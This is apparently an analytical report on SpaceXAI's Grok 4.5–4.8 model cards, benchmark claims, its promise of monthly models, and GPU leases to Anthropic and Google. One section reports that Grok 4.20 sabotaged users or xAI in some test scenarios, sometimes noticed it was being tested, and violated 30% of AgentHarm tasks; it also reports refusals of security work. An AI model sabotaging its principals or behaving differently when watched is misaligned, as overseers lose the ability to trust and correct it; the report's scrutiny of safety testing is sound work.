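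SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. xAI wrote in December that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, so SpaceXAI may have been referring to an unpublished one. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders cannot check whether Grok 4.5 was "sub-threshold" or tell how close it came to the limit.

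The card also describes some of the more general biology tests as "review triggers". Grok 4.5 did well on two of them, scoring 87.0% at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and 93.8% on computational biology. SpaceXAI did not say what score triggers a review or whether one took place.

### Why Opus first scored zero on hacking

CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. In the first card, SpaceXAI listed Grok 4.5 at 80.4%, GPT-5.5 at 73.7% and Opus 4.8 at 0.0%. According to a footnote, Anthropic's models had refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI had run Grok without its standard safeguards, so the Grok and Opus scores do not show which model is more capable.

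In the revised card, SpaceXAI replaced its rivals' scores with figures from their developers' own system cards, using results without safeguards where it could:

| Model | CyberGym |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% |

Grok's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 80.4 points to 2.3. Different companies ran the two models, so a gap that small does not show which is better. It does support Musk's claim that Grok was "close to" Opus, and in this field models with similar abilities are also similarly dangerous.

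The zero was still useful to customers, because a security team that needs to reproduce a known flaw before fixing it may get no help from Opus with its normal safeguards on. A fair comparison on that point would also need a CyberGym result for Grok with its safeguards on, which SpaceXAI did not report.

HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own cybersecurity test, runs each model with its normal safeguards. It counts how often the model helps with a request it should refuse and how often it refuses a harmless one. Testers need both counts because a model that refused everything would never help an attacker but would be useless to defenders.

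SpaceXAI originally called the first error "harmful compliance". In the revision, it renamed the error "harmful/dual-use compliance" and explained that the test includes borderline requests, but left the figures unchanged. Some of the requests counted against a model may therefore have had a legitimate purpose, such as checking the security of one's own network. SpaceXAI has not published the requests or its rules for classifying them.

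### Bias, honesty and sycophancy

Musk promoted Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios. The card's least flattering result was a bias rate of 20.4%, SpaceXAI's measure of how often the model favoured one side of a contentious issue in a factual answer or gave an opinion where it should have stayed neutral. SpaceXAI called this "contained". It gave no figures for other models, so the result does not show whether Grok is more or less biased than Opus. The contents page of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* no longer lists the test among the behaviour tests.

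The honesty result looks much better. On MASK, Grok 4.5 lied 0.67% of the time, compared with 27% for Grok 4.20 and 43% for Grok 4. The test gives a model a reason to lie and records its response, then uses a separate scenario to find out what the model believes. The grader counts the response as a lie if it contradicts those beliefs.

Part of that improvement may come from a change in grading. SpaceXAI used a version it calls MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. If 27 of a model's 100 answers were false and 26 of those were obvious role-play, the old rule would give a dishonesty rate of 27% and the new one 1%. SpaceXAI did not publish Grok 4.5's score under the old rule or Grok 4.20's under the new one.

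Either way, Grok 4.5 is far below the framework's 50% limit, but critics consider that limit nearly meaningless. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. xAI had also ignored the limit before. A version of the post on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, reported that the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% when xAI released it a week after publishing the policy. xAI's explanation was that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* pointed out that SB 53, which California's governor had just signed, would require companies to follow their own policies.

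Sycophancy is the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.5's accuracy on neutral questions with its accuracy when the user supplied misleading information, and found an average drop of 0.01%, or one answer in 10,000. This measure can miss changes that cancel out, such as five answers that go from right to wrong and five others that go from wrong to right. The measure in the April card included every changed answer, and Grok 4.20 changed 4% of its answers.

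### What the April card had covered

The April card for Grok 4.20 had a chapter on loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against the people responsible for it. An automated tool created scenarios that put pressure on the model and measured how often it misbehaved. In the sabotage scenarios, Grok 4.20 worked against the user 14% of the time and against xAI 4% of the time, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. Some of these cases involved evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as a plan to flood a village.

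xAI also checked whether Grok 4.20 realised it was being tested, since a model that does may behave better than usual. The model mentioned this in 9% of cases, and xAI acknowledged that it might have noticed in others without writing it down. Outside evaluators examined an early version for deception and scheming.

The Grok 4.5 card has no chapter on loss of control, no sabotage audit and no account of outside safety testing. SpaceXAI kept the honesty and sycophancy tests, which xAI's framework lists as relevant to loss of control, but dropped the tests of overconfidence and the ability to manipulate people. It added results on political and other bias, self-harm and child safety.

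SpaceXAI also left out AgentHarm, which tests whether a model refuses malicious tasks when it can use tools. That is a serious omission for a model sold mainly as an agent. The general refusal tests used prompts typical of a consumer chatbot, although Grok 4.5 was not yet available in SpaceXAI's consumer apps. SpaceXAI wrote that the results also apply to Grok Build, but April's results for Grok 4.20 give reason to doubt that chat tests predict how an agent behaves. That model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat but had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm.

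The card includes a new test of how far a model could help train and evaluate "new versions of itself". SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.5 and rival models 29 tasks from the work of the company's engineers, such as repairing training infrastructure and finding reward hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the tasks and GPT-5.5 refused one. SpaceXAI presented the ability to help with AI research as a benefit to researchers. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that reported the SB 53 complaint also described experts' concern that AI systems building their successors without human involvement could lead to a severe loss of control. SpaceXAI did not publish a sabotage audit showing how Grok 4.5 behaves when it does AI research.

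## The promise of a new model every month

In the June announcement, Musk also promised new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. Free Press Journal interpreted this as a plan for frequent releases. SpaceXAI released a model in each of July, August and September, but none in October or November. Only the September model, Grok 4.7, had a newer base than V9.

### What counts as training from scratch

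A model trained from scratch starts from random parameters and goes through all of pretraining. SpaceXAI could instead give an existing base such as V9 more supplemental training, or run more reinforcement learning on a finished model such as Grok 4.5. Both shortcuts can produce a better model to sell under a new number, but neither would meet Musk's promise.

The shortcuts can save a lot of computation. Training an existing base model on 2 trillion more tokens takes one thirtieth as much as pretraining a new one of the same size on 60 trillion.

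Customers can't see where training began, so they have to rely on what the developer discloses or on indirect signs, such as a different parameter count or a later pretraining data cutoff.

### The releases from July to December

| Month (2026) | Public release | Parameters, according to Musk | New base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Grok 4.5, on the 8th | 1.5 trillion | Yes, V9, which finished pretraining in May |
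| August | Grok 4.6, on the 12th | 1.5 trillion | None described |
| September | Grok 4.7, on the 21st | 2.1 trillion | Yes, larger than Grok 4.6's |
| October | None | – | – |
| November | None; Grok 4.8 in limited testing | 2.5 trillion | Apparently |
| December, to the 7th | None; Grok 4.8 still in testing | 2.5 trillion | Apparently |

July counts only on a generous reading, because V9 had finished pretraining a month before Musk made the promise.

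On 28 July, Musk changed the plan for August. BASENOR's *Grok 4.5, 4.6, and Tavily* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 would keep 1.5 trillion parameters and have "significantly improved SFT & RL" (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion parameters, would follow a few weeks later. He did not openly withdraw the promise, but the August model no longer fitted it.

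SpaceXAI's documents support this reading of Grok 4.6. In the model card, SpaceXAI writes that the model "extends Grok 4.5" and belongs to its "1.5T-scale model family". Both models have a pretraining cutoff of January 2026. The improvements SpaceXAI describes came after pretraining. It ran the supplemental training for longer, used Grok 4.5 to write example answers, and added reinforcement learning for jobs such as web development and computer-aided design. SpaceXAI does not say outright that it reused V9, but it would have had good reason to advertise a new base, as it did a month later.

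Musk next promised Grok 4.7 for about 12 September, according to *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The model came out nine days after that date. *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave a possible reason for the delay. The penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning may have been too strong, so the model stopped early on hard tasks and did not check its work properly. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed this before the release, since its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises a model that works longer on difficult tasks and checks its work more carefully.

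SpaceXAI and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* both describe Grok 4.7's base as new and larger than its predecessor's, so the companies probably trained it from scratch. Developers can also build a larger model by copying parts of a smaller one, but neither company mentions doing so.

In mid-September, Musk expected the next planned model, Grok 4.8, to finish pretraining that week and begin reinforcement learning. Eight weeks later, on 10 November, he announced that it had entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He described it as very different from Grok 4.7 but was not yet impressed.

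Musk planned to give the model to some users of Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's personal assistant, that week and spend one or two more weeks refining it. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) noted on 6 December that this period had passed. A week earlier, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, had found no public price, benchmark result or release date. On 7 December, 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reported that several versions were still in beta. A teaser image with a faint "9" had prompted speculation about a release on 9 December, but SpaceXAI had not confirmed that date.

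SpaceXAI therefore met the strict wording of the promise in September, and arguably in July. Even if any new model counts, it kept the promise in only three of the five full months. Releasing Grok 4.8 in December would keep it for another month but would not make up for missing October and November.

### What limits the pace

A company does not have to make a whole model in a month to release one every month. It can start the next model before it finishes the last, and the number it must work on at once is:

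models in progress = time to make one model ÷ time between releases

Grok 4.5 was publicly released 44 days after V9 finished pretraining. SpaceXAI has not published how long the pretraining took. If it took two months, each model takes about three and a half months in total, and monthly releases require three or four models in progress at any time. That was within the company's stated plans. 凤凰网 reported that Musk said on 8 April that seven models were training at once at Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

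Each of these runs needs its own chips, and larger models need more of them. Suppose the share of active parameters stays the same and the developer increases the training text in proportion to the model's size. The computation then rises with the square of the size. Compared with V9, that gives:

- Grok 4.7: (2.1 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 2.0 times as much
- Grok 4.8: (2.5 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 2.8 times as much

A training run that took two months for V9 would take about four months for Grok 4.7 and five and a half for Grok 4.8 on the same number of GPUs. Musk was promising frequent releases of increasingly large models, so SpaceXAI would have had to assign more GPUs to each run, start the runs earlier or train on less text.

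Some of the work on successive models can't overlap. SpaceXAI needed a working Grok 4.5 before using it to write examples for Grok 4.6. Some faults, such as the length penalty in Grok 4.7, appear only during reinforcement learning, when little time is left before the planned release.

Software is another bottleneck. For Grok 4.8, the company replaced JAX, a Google library for the calculations in training, and SGLang, an open-source program for running models, with its own systems in C and C++. In the posts EconoTimes reported, Musk attributed the delay to this rewrite and did not mention a chip shortage. In December he estimated the work at about six to eight months and said that engineers who had written software for SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket had taken part. He expects future models to benefit. The rewrite may have kept SpaceXAI from releasing models in the autumn,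 but it could speed up later releases.

### The chips leased to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX rents out hundreds of thousands of GPUs that it might otherwise use for Grok. In its May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Bloomberg reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

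The companies later enlarged the deal. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October puts the total at up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings. *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Google's lease runs from October 2026 to June 2029. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) describes a SpaceX filing that contains the lease's exit terms.

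| Lease | Monthly fee | GPUs | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | – | Either side, on 90 days' notice from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | Google, on 90 days' notice from 2027 |

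The exit terms determine when SpaceX could take the chips back. In June it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, that it could use Anthropic's capacity for its own models if the agreements ended. It could have recovered that capacity by early November under the June terms, but under the October terms it must wait until at least April 2027 for one agreement and late May for the other, long after the period covered by the promise of monthly models.

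The leases also show how much income SpaceX gives up when it trains a model. Anthropic's June fee is about $3,800 per GPU per month, and Google's is about $8,400. If SpaceX used 50,000 GPUs for two months to pretrain a new base model, it would give up roughly $380 million to $840 million in rent. The range is rough because the leases cover different mixes of chips.

Leasing probably explains less of the delay than software does. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with slow connections and mismatched chips when it linked Colossus 1 to its other data centres. The deal Anthropic first announced in May covered more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, about two-thirds of the number in the June prospectus. Much of the leased capacity was therefore poorly suited to training Grok. The other 100,000 or so leased GPUs, apparently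 at Colossus 2, could have supported at least one more large run.

### How Grok 4.6 compared with Opus

Grok 4.6 was a large improvement even though it apparently had the same base as Grok 4.5. Its model card includes ten tests of coding, office work and engineering with scores for Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Outside organisations ran all of them except 3DCodeBench, for which the card lists no tester. The Grok scores are for high effort and the Opus scores are for max effort.

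| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE | 53.6% | 56.4% | 43.9% | 63.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 56.6% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0% | 65.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 29.4% | 31.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7% | 26.0% | 21.1% | 43.5% |
| APEX-Agents | 47.1% | 57.5% | 56.2% | 60.6% |
| EEBench | 50.9% | 53.0% | 51.4% | 61.6% |
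| 3DCodeBench | 49.8% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1,526 | 1,753 | 1,588 | 1,849 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1,313 | 1,577 | 1,340 | 1,715 |

Grok 4.5 trailed Opus 4.8 on eight of these tests, although some of the gaps were tiny. Grok 4.6, released five weeks later, beat Opus 4.8 on nine. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, which beat Grok 4.6 on nine.

SpaceXAI claimed in July that Grok 4.5 was "exceptionally capable" at long engineering tasks. It had put Grok three points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the SWE-Marathon benchmark, but when the company Abundant AI ran version 1.1, Opus led by 19 points. Opus may have gained from running in Anthropic's own harness, but the result still leaves little support for SpaceXAI's claim.

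Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 61 points on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Fable 5 and two behind Opus 5. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) treated the result as Musk's return to the top tier of AI developers. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects that would take people weeks, Grok 4.6 finished tasks in about 53 turns on average, compared with 103 for Opus 5, and read a quarter as many tokens.

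Grok 4.6 cost more to run than Grok 4.5, averaging $0.84 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, up from $0.31 for Grok 4.5 in July. The two figures are only roughly comparable because Artificial Analysis had revised some of the tests in between. SpaceXAI had kept its main prices at $2 and $6 per million tokens but raised the price of cached input from $0.30 to $0.50. Grok 4.6 probably also used more tokens per task.

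### What the new base added to Grok 4.7

Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models, according to The Standard, but it came first on only two of the seven tests in the main table of SpaceXAI's launch post, electrical engineering and legal work. Fable 5.1, an update of Anthropic's Fable 5, led on four, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 57.9% to Grok's 38.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on DeepSWE, where Grok beat Fable by one point. Grok's output tokens cost less than an eighth as much as Fable's, so Grok could still be the better choice for many jobs.

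The same table makes the improvement over Grok 4.6 look larger than it was. Most of the scores compare Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort. On EEBench, SpaceXAI shows a rise from 53.0% to 64.0%, but Grok 4.6 had already scored 60.0% at xhigh, so the gain at equal effort was 4 points.

DeepSWE allows a fairer comparison because both models ran at high effort. Grok 4.7 gained about 6 points over Grok 4.6, which had gained about 12 over Grok 4.5 without a new base. This suggests that training a new model from scratch every month was not necessarily the fastest way to improve Grok. It doesn't prove that the larger base was a poor choice, because gains usually get harder as scores rise.

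SpaceXAI also built new safeguards for Grok 4.7 and said that, of the models it had tested, Grok 4.7 was the strongest at refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to trick it. On a newer version of HackerBench, the company's own cybersecurity test, Grok 4.7 let 3.3% of risky requests through.

### Where Grok stood in early December

Grok 4.7 was still SpaceXAI's newest public model in early December, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger ones during the autumn. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Grok 4.7 was also well behind Fable 5.2 on the firm's coding-agent index.

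On 10 November, a user on X asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to Schock. He has also reportedly told Cursor staff that Grok was falling behind. These admissions are more credible than his launch predictions because he had nothing to gain from them.

Anthropic had released a stronger public model than Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, the day before. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, about twice the rate of Opus 5.5.

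Musk expects Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5. In November he thought that might take another two or three months, which would mean January or February 2027. According to 凤凰网, the plan at the end of 2025 was to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026.
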